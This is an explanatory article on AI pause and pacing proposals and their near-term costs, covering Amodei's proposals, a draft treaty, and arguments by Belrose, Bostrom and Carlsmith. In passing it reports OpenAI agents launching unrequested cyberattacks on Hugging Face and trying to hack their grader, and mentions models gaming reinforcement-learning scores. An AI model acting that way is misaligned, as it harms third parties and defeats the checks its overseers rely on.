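# Near-term harms of a moratorium on advanced AI: effects on research, security and competition

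## What a moratorium would stop, and who has proposed one

A moratorium on advanced AI, usually called a pause, is a temporary halt on training AI models beyond a stated level of capability or computing power. It would apply to frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached so far. Models already in use would keep running. Supporters want time for research on making AI systems safe, and for laws and institutions to catch up. Opponents think a halt would do harm, for example by letting less careful developers take the lead.

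Near-term harms are those that occur during a moratorium or in the months after it ends, when developers start training again. Nobody has measured them directly, because no general moratorium on AI has ever been in force. The evidence comes mostly from formal models of technology races and from shorter pauses by single companies. In American politics, "AI moratorium" has also meant a 2025 Republican proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which CNA covered in *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

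### How a frontier model is made

Developers build a frontier model in stages, and the proposals differ in which stage they would stop.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains a neural network to predict each next piece of an enormous quantity of text and other data. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to improve later predictions. This is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, and the one in which a model acquires its basic capabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It needs data centres full of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, together known in the field as "compute".

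Compute is also the easiest thing to write into a rule, because engineers can count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a legislative framework that would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP. It would cover only those who also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic eventually wants to switch to thresholds based on capability, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall.

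A freshly pre-trained model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning, in which they set it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models learn much of their skill at long coding jobs this way. They can also learn unwanted behaviour, such as gaming the score, so safety researchers care a lot about this stage. Staff and sometimes outsiders then test whether the model can do dangerous things, like breaking into computer systems, and whether it behaves as intended. Finally, the developer releases the model, either to everyone or only to a few approved customers.

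One more step used to attract little attention. Before release, and often long before, the company puts the new model to work on its own research. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post of June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May. They also described a test in which Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 managed roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (Favaro and Clark warn against reading these multiples as speedups of real training runs.)

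This trend ultimately leads to recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point, but the possibility drives most of the 2026 proposals. It is also why it matters whether a moratorium applies to training or only to release. A ban on releases alone would still let a company use its best model in-house to build a better one. A halt on training would prevent this, but it would also rule out all the other uses a new model might have had.

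### Five designs

The proposals fall into five types: a voluntary halt by one company, a national halt, a halt agreed between states, pacing, and a release delay.

A single company can pause on its own. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, while continuing smaller-scale research. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) opens by calling this a postponed release, which understates it because Anthropic held back the start of training. OpenAI had earlier slowed work on one of its models, Astra. But when one company pauses alone, its competitors continue. Anthropic argued in June that such a pause would change which company leads and accomplish little else. It had already acted on that reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause training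 if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* recounts.

A national halt would bind every developer in one country by law. The closest proposal before the US Congress is a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which Common Dreams covers in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill would impose a permanent ban, so it isn't strictly a moratorium. Representative Ro Khanna wants to pause or ban only AI that improves itself, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Developers abroad could continue under either proposal.

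*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes terms for a halt agreed between states. The hard part is checking that everyone has stopped. Favaro and Clark pointed out in the Anthropic post that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that the inputs to a run have many innocent uses, and that anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. States would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who decides. Arms-control treaties show that such checking is possible, but the inspection systems and the trust behind them took decades to build.

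Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Developers keep training models, but they might have to wait between steps or pass a safety check before the next one. According to Noahpinion, the biggest open question in the debate over pacing is whether to limit the use of AI to design better AI.

The mildest design is a release delay, where the public waits for a finished model while development continues. The US government caused something close to this in 2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then had to hold back general access to GPT-5.6 and offer it in limited tiers, because officials saw in it the kind of abilities that had led to the curbs on Anthropic. Such measures delay users' access to a model and may give defenders time to prepare for it, but they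 don't directly slow development of the next one.

### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

The modern argument began in March 2023, when Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. AI companies did not pause. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them, and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

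Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He wrote in 2026 that the models of that time could barely act on their own and could not deceive anyone in a serious way, so studying their alignment (how well their aims match what people intend) would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. He believes today's models are worth studying, so extra time would be much more useful now. One of the main disagreements is whether safety researchers need strong models to study or would make more progress if the models stopped advancing for a while.

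The idea came back in June 2026 with the Anthropic post on self-improvement. In it, Favaro and Clark said they wanted governments and companies to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, and promised research on how developers could verify one another's compliance. They expected that Anthropic would slow or pause if such a system existed and other frontier developers verifiably did the same. They did not ask anyone to stop in June, but reporters and critics often treated the post as a demand to stop. Axios later described it as a call for a global pause, and the Internet Governance Project (2026), a group sceptical of the concern behind the post, discussed it alongside the 2023 letter. Fortune (2026) was more accurate, reporting the condition that several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, would have to stop on the same terms.

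Pacing the Frontier (2026) is a short statement released on 28 July. The published version had 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not yet exist.

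The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for a way to slow AI development but takes no position on when to use it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought this explained much of the support, since people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. OpenAI's endorsement fits that reading, as the company said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The number of signatures is therefore a much better guide to how many insiders expect trouble than to how many would accept a halt.

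### Autumn 2026

On 12 September Amodei went further and asked for an immediate slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

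He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support.
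- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. He hoped it would add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

Two of his rivals, Musk, who runs xAI, and OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman, agreed with his concerns the same day, and Altman said OpenAI had discussed pausing tests of its technology, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support, The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of these companies with their chips, dismissed the risks as overblown.

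President Trump refused the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he allowed for some guardrails but named none. WYSO reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us". Amodei had not proposed one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them and to stop pretending that they needed permission. That is a fair answer to a company that only wants to stop by itself, but it does not address the second and third steps, which no company can take alone.

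The Chinese government also responded coolly. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and had backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Guo objected to the hostile framing at least as much as to slowing down, so it is unclear how China would respond to an offer without the chip controls.

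On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's new official name for AI). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and none of its four layers of control limits how fast anyone develops AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, with safeguards covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and against models breaking into systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees the process and sees that problems get fixed. The signatories acknowledged that it may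 make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

Amodei returned with a plan for legislation on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered five principles. The details below follow Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

- Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as at release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
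- Government bodies or licensed third parties would test and audit models. Where the risk to society was unacceptable, the authorities could block a release, or even training and use inside the company.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- After a big jump in capability, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
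- If a model reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security standards, the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

The wait is the most novel of these. The company could continue training during it, with help from its older models, but would have to keep its newest model out of that work while human researchers learned what it was like. Anthropic said in June that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would last roughly half to three-quarters of one doubling. Anthropic is trying out a much shorter wait of 14 days from the end of training, during which it may still use the model for security and safety research if it judges internal use safe. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that the company has also held back the internal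 use of one advanced model.

The blocking powers make pacing hard to distinguish from a pause. An agency that can forbid a training run can halt one company, and if several companies failed the same standard at once, the result would look much like a moratorium. Amodei nevertheless called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. This seems to conflict with his own company's view in June that the option of a pause would be good for the world. The two are compatible if Anthropic wants the option and hopes never to use it, but Amodei did not say so. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, wanted him to say plainly whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. If it would, the objection is about China and verification,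 and a good enough treaty could meet it. If Amodei would reject even that pause, his case has to rest on the benefits of AI and his confidence that developers can make it safe.

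## The view that a pause would do more harm than good

Amodei describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", which combines two objections. The first is that some developers and countries would carry on during any real pause, and that a partial pause is worse than none. The second is that even a pause everyone observed would do more harm than good. Many opponents of a pause hold both views.

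### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) is an early and unusually full statement of the case. It was written for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI risk discuss it. Belrose was head of interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, at the research group EleutherAI. She was optimistic about alignment and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from technical alignment failure at 1–2%. She argued that a pause would weaken safety research, make a sudden jump in capabilities more likely, and push AI work underground or abroad. In the comments she explained that she meant each of these as a reason by itself.

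Belrose argues that researchers make AI safe much as engineers make anything safe, by trying something, watching how it fails and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well. As evidence, she pointed out that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, and she thinks much of it left the field with misleading ideas. Her argument works only if researchers have little left to learn from existing models and if those lessons transfer poorly to stronger ones.

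Commenters on *AI pause will likely backfire* disputed both premises. One estimated that GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of work. Another thought that the early theorists had struggled because nobody knew what kind of system advanced AI would be. Most people now expect it to come from deep learning, so at least some lessons from today's networks should carry over. Someone else pointed out that capabilities progress would stop too, so safety research could hardly fall further behind. Belrose partly conceded, saying she expected considerably worse research but not a literal return to pure theory.

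Events since then have supported both sides. Today's models misbehave in ways that GPT-4 could not, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so researchers would have plenty to study during a pause now. But nobody could have studied that behaviour in 2023, which supports Belrose's argument.

Belrose worries about a sudden jump because most pause proposals cover training but not chip-making. Hardware would keep improving during a pause, and developers could exploit the accumulated gains (a "compute overhang") all at once when it ended. She thinks nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI lies in such jumps, because they leave no time to correct mistakes. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause, but only about a third more after one year. On her figures, the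 objection is much stronger against long pauses than short ones, although she did not count the extra chips that companies would buy during the pause.

One commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that the real mistake would be to set the limit on training compute too low. Suppose that dangerous AI would take a training run of 10^30 FLOP. A cap of 10^23, far below the roughly 2 × 10^25 used to train GPT-4, would soon be easy to evade and might let other countries overtake. A cap of 10^28 would still delay dangerous AI. Developers would eventually build dangerous AI anyway, through better algorithms and by using more compute when they run a model, so there might never be a moment when everyone unpauses and capabilities leap. The commenter admitted that nobody knows how much compute dangerous AI would take.

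Belrose considered a worldwide treaty very unlikely, since each country could gain wealth and military power by staying out or cheating. She expected a realistic pause to bind only some Western countries. She predicted that illegal labs in those countries would rent chips abroad, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would work for foreign labs, often remotely. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily in AI while they had the chance, and the paused countries might even be tempted to attack them. Law-abiding labs would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and safety researchers might have to wait for official permission to run experiments. As outsiders caught up, politicians would want to lift the pause quickly, which would make a jump in capabilities more likely.

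David Manheim, who had written his own essay for the debate, called this a straw man. He wanted governments to start monitoring compute and enforcing existing laws immediately, as steps toward an international agreement restricting dangerous systems. In the thread under *AI pause will likely backfire*, someone challenged him to name a powerful and profitable technology that the world had effectively banned. He offered CFCs, the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, and human cloning, but conceded that neither was quite what the challenger had in mind. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stop-gap does not bring about an international treaty.

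Another commenter noticed that her predictions are not all consistent with each other. Governments are unlikely to risk a war over AI if they see it as ordinary enough to leave chip-making alone, and if they would risk a war, they would be unlikely to let friendly countries host the banned labs.

Belrose would oppose even a global pause that worked. She guessed that it would carry a 30–40% chance of tyranny, because enforcing it would very likely require some form of global government. Manheim replied that decades of controls on nuclear weapons have produced no such government. Belrose puts the chance of alignment failure at 1–2%, so her conclusion follows from her two estimates almost regardless of how a pause would affect research or chips. Someone who shared one commenter's 40% estimate of doom could accept much of what she says about research and chips and still want the pause, if they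 thought the extra time would help.

Holly Elmore, an activist who campaigns for a pause, thought the dispute depended on the opening of the essay, where Belrose put the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium because societies don't pause most new technologies. Another commenter objected that a pause, like any other policy, should only need to do more good than harm in expectation. That is right if one trusts the estimates of good and harm. When estimates are as unreliable as these, people rely on their default assumptions, which differ between the two sides.

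### The careful stop first

Another argument against a partial pause is that it would make frontier AI development more dangerous, even without a black market or a compute overhang. The developers who care most about safety are the most likely to stop when asked, so a pause that depends on goodwill would leave less careful developers in the lead. This would increase the danger even if no developer behaved worse than before. The same applies to countries if those that would sign a treaty are also those that would have regulated AI sensibly.

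This view was Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The original policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards if a model crossed a set level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

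Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one company stopped to build safeguards and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry. It commits to following the stricter set only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so its argument rested on a forecast about competitors, without an example of a careful developer stopping and a careless one taking over.

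In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with competitors. It had trouble telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. A single company might also be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place. RAND, an American research institute, has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Even without competitors, a company with these problems could not tell when its promise required it to pause, and might be unable to meet the conditions for resuming.

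The post also contains some evidence against the selection argument. Within a few months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Anthropic found that it could introduce its 2025 safeguards against weapons misuse on its own at reasonable cost. So competitors sometimes copy a careful developer instead of exploiting its caution. But adopting a written policy is much easier than halting training, so I would not expect competitors to copy a halt.

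Amodei calls this kind of copying the "Race to the Top", and it explains much of his preference for pacing over a halt. He thinks the danger of AI depends on how developers train, test and look inside their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the idea that the risk is fixed. A company can persuade others to adopt better practices only while it is in the field, and it has more influence when it is ahead, although he admits that being ahead also speeds everyone up. To encourage copying, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

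Amodei also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. A developer that stops alone gives up this influence and these defences, while one that slows down keeps most of both and gains some time. The problem with this reasoning is that it could justify building any model, however dangerous, because somebody less careful could build it instead. Amodei does set a limit in principle, which is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

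President Trump and Speaker Johnson make a simpler case when they warn about losing the lead to China. Their argument requires only that foreign developers be rivals, not that they be careless.

The usual answer is a treaty. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, rejects that answer because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when countries ratified it, and four more states have acquired them since. The piece credits American protection, more than the treaty, with keeping allies from building bombs. It also argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools, since Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. But four new nuclear states in more than half a century can also count as a success, and Manheim cited the same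 treaty as one that mostly worked. In any case, the officials' objection applies to a halt that China does not join. If both countries verifiably stopped today, the United States would keep its lead, which is what Trump says he wants.

### What people would lose by waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI risk, has made a different argument, that people would die because of the delay itself. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could prevent most of those deaths.

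Bostrom counts only the length and quality of life of people alive now. Excluding future generations matters a great deal, because he argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if the delays made extinction less likely.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which works out at roughly 1,400 years of life. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

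(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the same formula would put the limit at 33%.

To consider when to launch, he then assumes that the risk falls over time as safety research advances, while about one in 40 people die each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if research raises the chance of surviving the launch by a larger percentage than ordinary deaths reduce the number of people alive to see it. On these assumptions, if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year of research has to cut it by about two percentage points to justify the wait.

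The best delay is longest when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, people die during a delay that barely reduces the risk. Bostrom typically finds that the best delay is under ten years, unless the risk is very high and progress is slow. The best delay is longer if people are reluctant to gamble the years they already have, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

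The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to advance very quickly for some weeks or months once developers have AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) to work on, then stay fast for about a year before slowing down. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like Belrose's similar claim about safety research, this burst of progress is an assumption. By this reasoning, a moratorium on training models stronger than today's would come too early, unless today's models are already close to AGI. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is closer to Bostrom's plan, though much narrower.

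Even a well-timed pause could go wrong, and Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, might backfire. Several match Belrose's, such as work moving elsewhere and enforcement turning oppressive. Among the others:

- A pause that comes too early looks pointless, and people become less willing to pause later, when it would help.
- An exemption for national security pushes AI work into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work.
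- Badly designed rules add paperwork and slow useful applications without reducing the real risks.
- The economy falls into recession, and people fight harder over what is left.
- The world stays exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced, including those from the AI it already has.
- A temporary halt hardens into a permanent ban.

The list gives no probabilities, so it can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Bostrom grants that calls for a pause might also help, for example by bringing more money to safety research, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that the best timeline all things considered depends on important factors he left out. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless read the paper as an argument for accelerationism,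 which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label fits the scenarios in which Bostrom would hurry towards AGI, but it leaves out the pause he would make once AGI is reached.

Patients could still benefit from existing medical AI during a pause of a year or two in frontier training, because hospitals could go on using it. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported in The Lancet in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues compared breast screening by radiologists using AI with the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Developers could probably keep improving such software during a pause too, since a program that reads one kind of X-ray needs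 far less compute than a frontier model.

A pause would therefore do medical harm by delaying treatments that nobody has yet, and the amount of harm depends on what is holding them up. A year's pause could delay a cure by a year if discovery is the bottleneck, but by less if researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

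Businesses would also miss the gains from better models, though they could keep the ones they have, which many are still learning to use. Investors who paid for data centres in the hope of stronger models might pull back, which seems the most direct way a pause could cause the recession on Bostrom's list.

Progress in ordinary medicine would also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without AGI. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He notes that such a breakthrough could come from specialised AI, which a moratorium on frontier models could still allow.

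## The view that the near-term costs are worth paying

Many supporters of a moratorium accept that it would do harm. The most detailed plan for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues concede that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also concede that inspections might leak secrets and that governments might abuse their enforcement powers. They agree with their opponents that a partial pause would fail, because if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

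They mainly argue that these costs are small compared with the danger of racing. They write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and that societies routinely take strict precautions against far less likely disasters. They also think that designing the treaty carefully would avoid much of the harm. Readers will find the comparison more or less persuasive depending on how dangerous they think AI is, but the claim about design is easier to check because the draft treaty spells out the rules.

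### The draft agreement

The November 2025 draft has 15 articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to any country. They would form its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the Council would organise inspections.

The treaty would limit training by compute:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody could give a model that already exists more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.
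- For any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, open its data to inspectors and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

The top limit is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and a tenth of the level at which Anthropic's proposed law would begin to apply. The draft therefore goes further than a freeze at today's level. People could keep using today's frontier models, but no company could train a replacement on a similar scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Algorithms also improve, so each year developers need only about a third as much compute to reach the same capability. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP chosen in late 2025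 would already have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 to have the same effect.

To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. A cluster of that size could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so hiding one would be a poor way to evade the limits.

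Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them under supervision. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the agreement would normally get none. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because very few companies can make advanced AI chips and the largest data centres use so much power that they can't be hidden.

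A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice. But the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so China or the United States could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft therefore relies heavily on each country's own spies and on whistleblowers, who would get asylum. As a last resort, it authorises countries to sabotage or bomb data centres being used to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that saying so openly would deter cheats, although a mistaken strike could start the kind of war that a treaty is supposed to prevent.

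The agreement would have no end date, and its authors think a halt might have to last decades. They say five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. A country could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

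### Would the research ban stop safety work?

A limit on compute would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable AI with less of it. The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered groups of chips, and on better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Officials would interview researchers who had worked on these subjects and track where they went next.

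Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they take no pleasure in it. They hope the ban will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field.

On safety work, they reply that the ban covers only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. They want the world to use the halt to work on alignment, among other problems. The technical body could also exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP. But the article on restricted research has no exemption for alignment, though it expressly permits work on applications such as medical diagnosis.

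How much this matters depends on the kind of safety research. Someone who studies the inside of an existing model doesn't have to train a better one, so most interpretability work should be legal. Research on changing how models behave is harder to classify, because many alignment techniques are also training techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, started as a way to make models do what people want, and it also made chatbots far more useful. Under the draft, officials might restrict a new technique like that because it increased capabilities. Anyone testing it in a run above 10^22 FLOP would need it on the approved list, and either Council member could veto adding it. Belrose predicted that safety researchers would have to wait for official permission, and under the draft, those doing this kind of work would have to.

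The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do so, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how companies trained them. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, so a treaty signed now would probably need those extra controls. They would be much more intrusive because officials would have to know what people were asking their models to do.

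### Carlsmith's case for a few years

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* on 19 March 2026. He shares the worry about superintelligence but is much less sure that a long global halt could work. He wants governments to "build the brakes" now, so that they can slow AI down if the evidence becomes more worrying. He thinks even a few extra years would be valuable. Katja Grace argued earlier, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that people who worried about AI were dismissing the idea of slowing it down without thinking it through.

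Carlsmith argues that anyone who believes humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing AI down, but who rules out doing so, is in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

He then estimates how much a delay must reduce the risk from misaligned AI to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at around 0.1%. He concludes that even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mostly about future generations. He thinks safety researchers could easily achieve the required reduction for at least the first few years.

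Bostrom's threshold of about two percentage points, for a 20% risk of catastrophe, is higher mostly because he assumed that 2.5% of people die each year. With Carlsmith's death rate, the same method requires a cut of only about 0.6 points. Carlsmith says he has not fully worked out why their death rates differ. Bostrom's assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, while Carlsmith's is the share of people who now die each year. Carlsmith's seems more appropriate for a pause of a few years. Over several decades, the people alive today would grow old, and their death rate would rise past Bostrom's figure.

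Carlsmith also criticises some fellow supporters of a halt, who he thinks sometimes talk as though a 1% risk would justify one, or as though it should continue until somebody comes close to proving that AI is safe. Because waiting has its own risks, he would keep asking whether another year of it was still worthwhile. He also rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical safety research and campaign only for a ban.

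Carlsmith would have developers pass a safety review before each new level of capability, rather than make one long pause. In the meantime, researchers would study real AI systems and use AI to do much of the alignment work, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Scher and colleagues consider relying on AI for this an irresponsible gamble, since early systems capable of the work might themselves be misaligned. Carlsmith answers that a halt of several decades would probably break down, so someone needs to make progress while it lasts.

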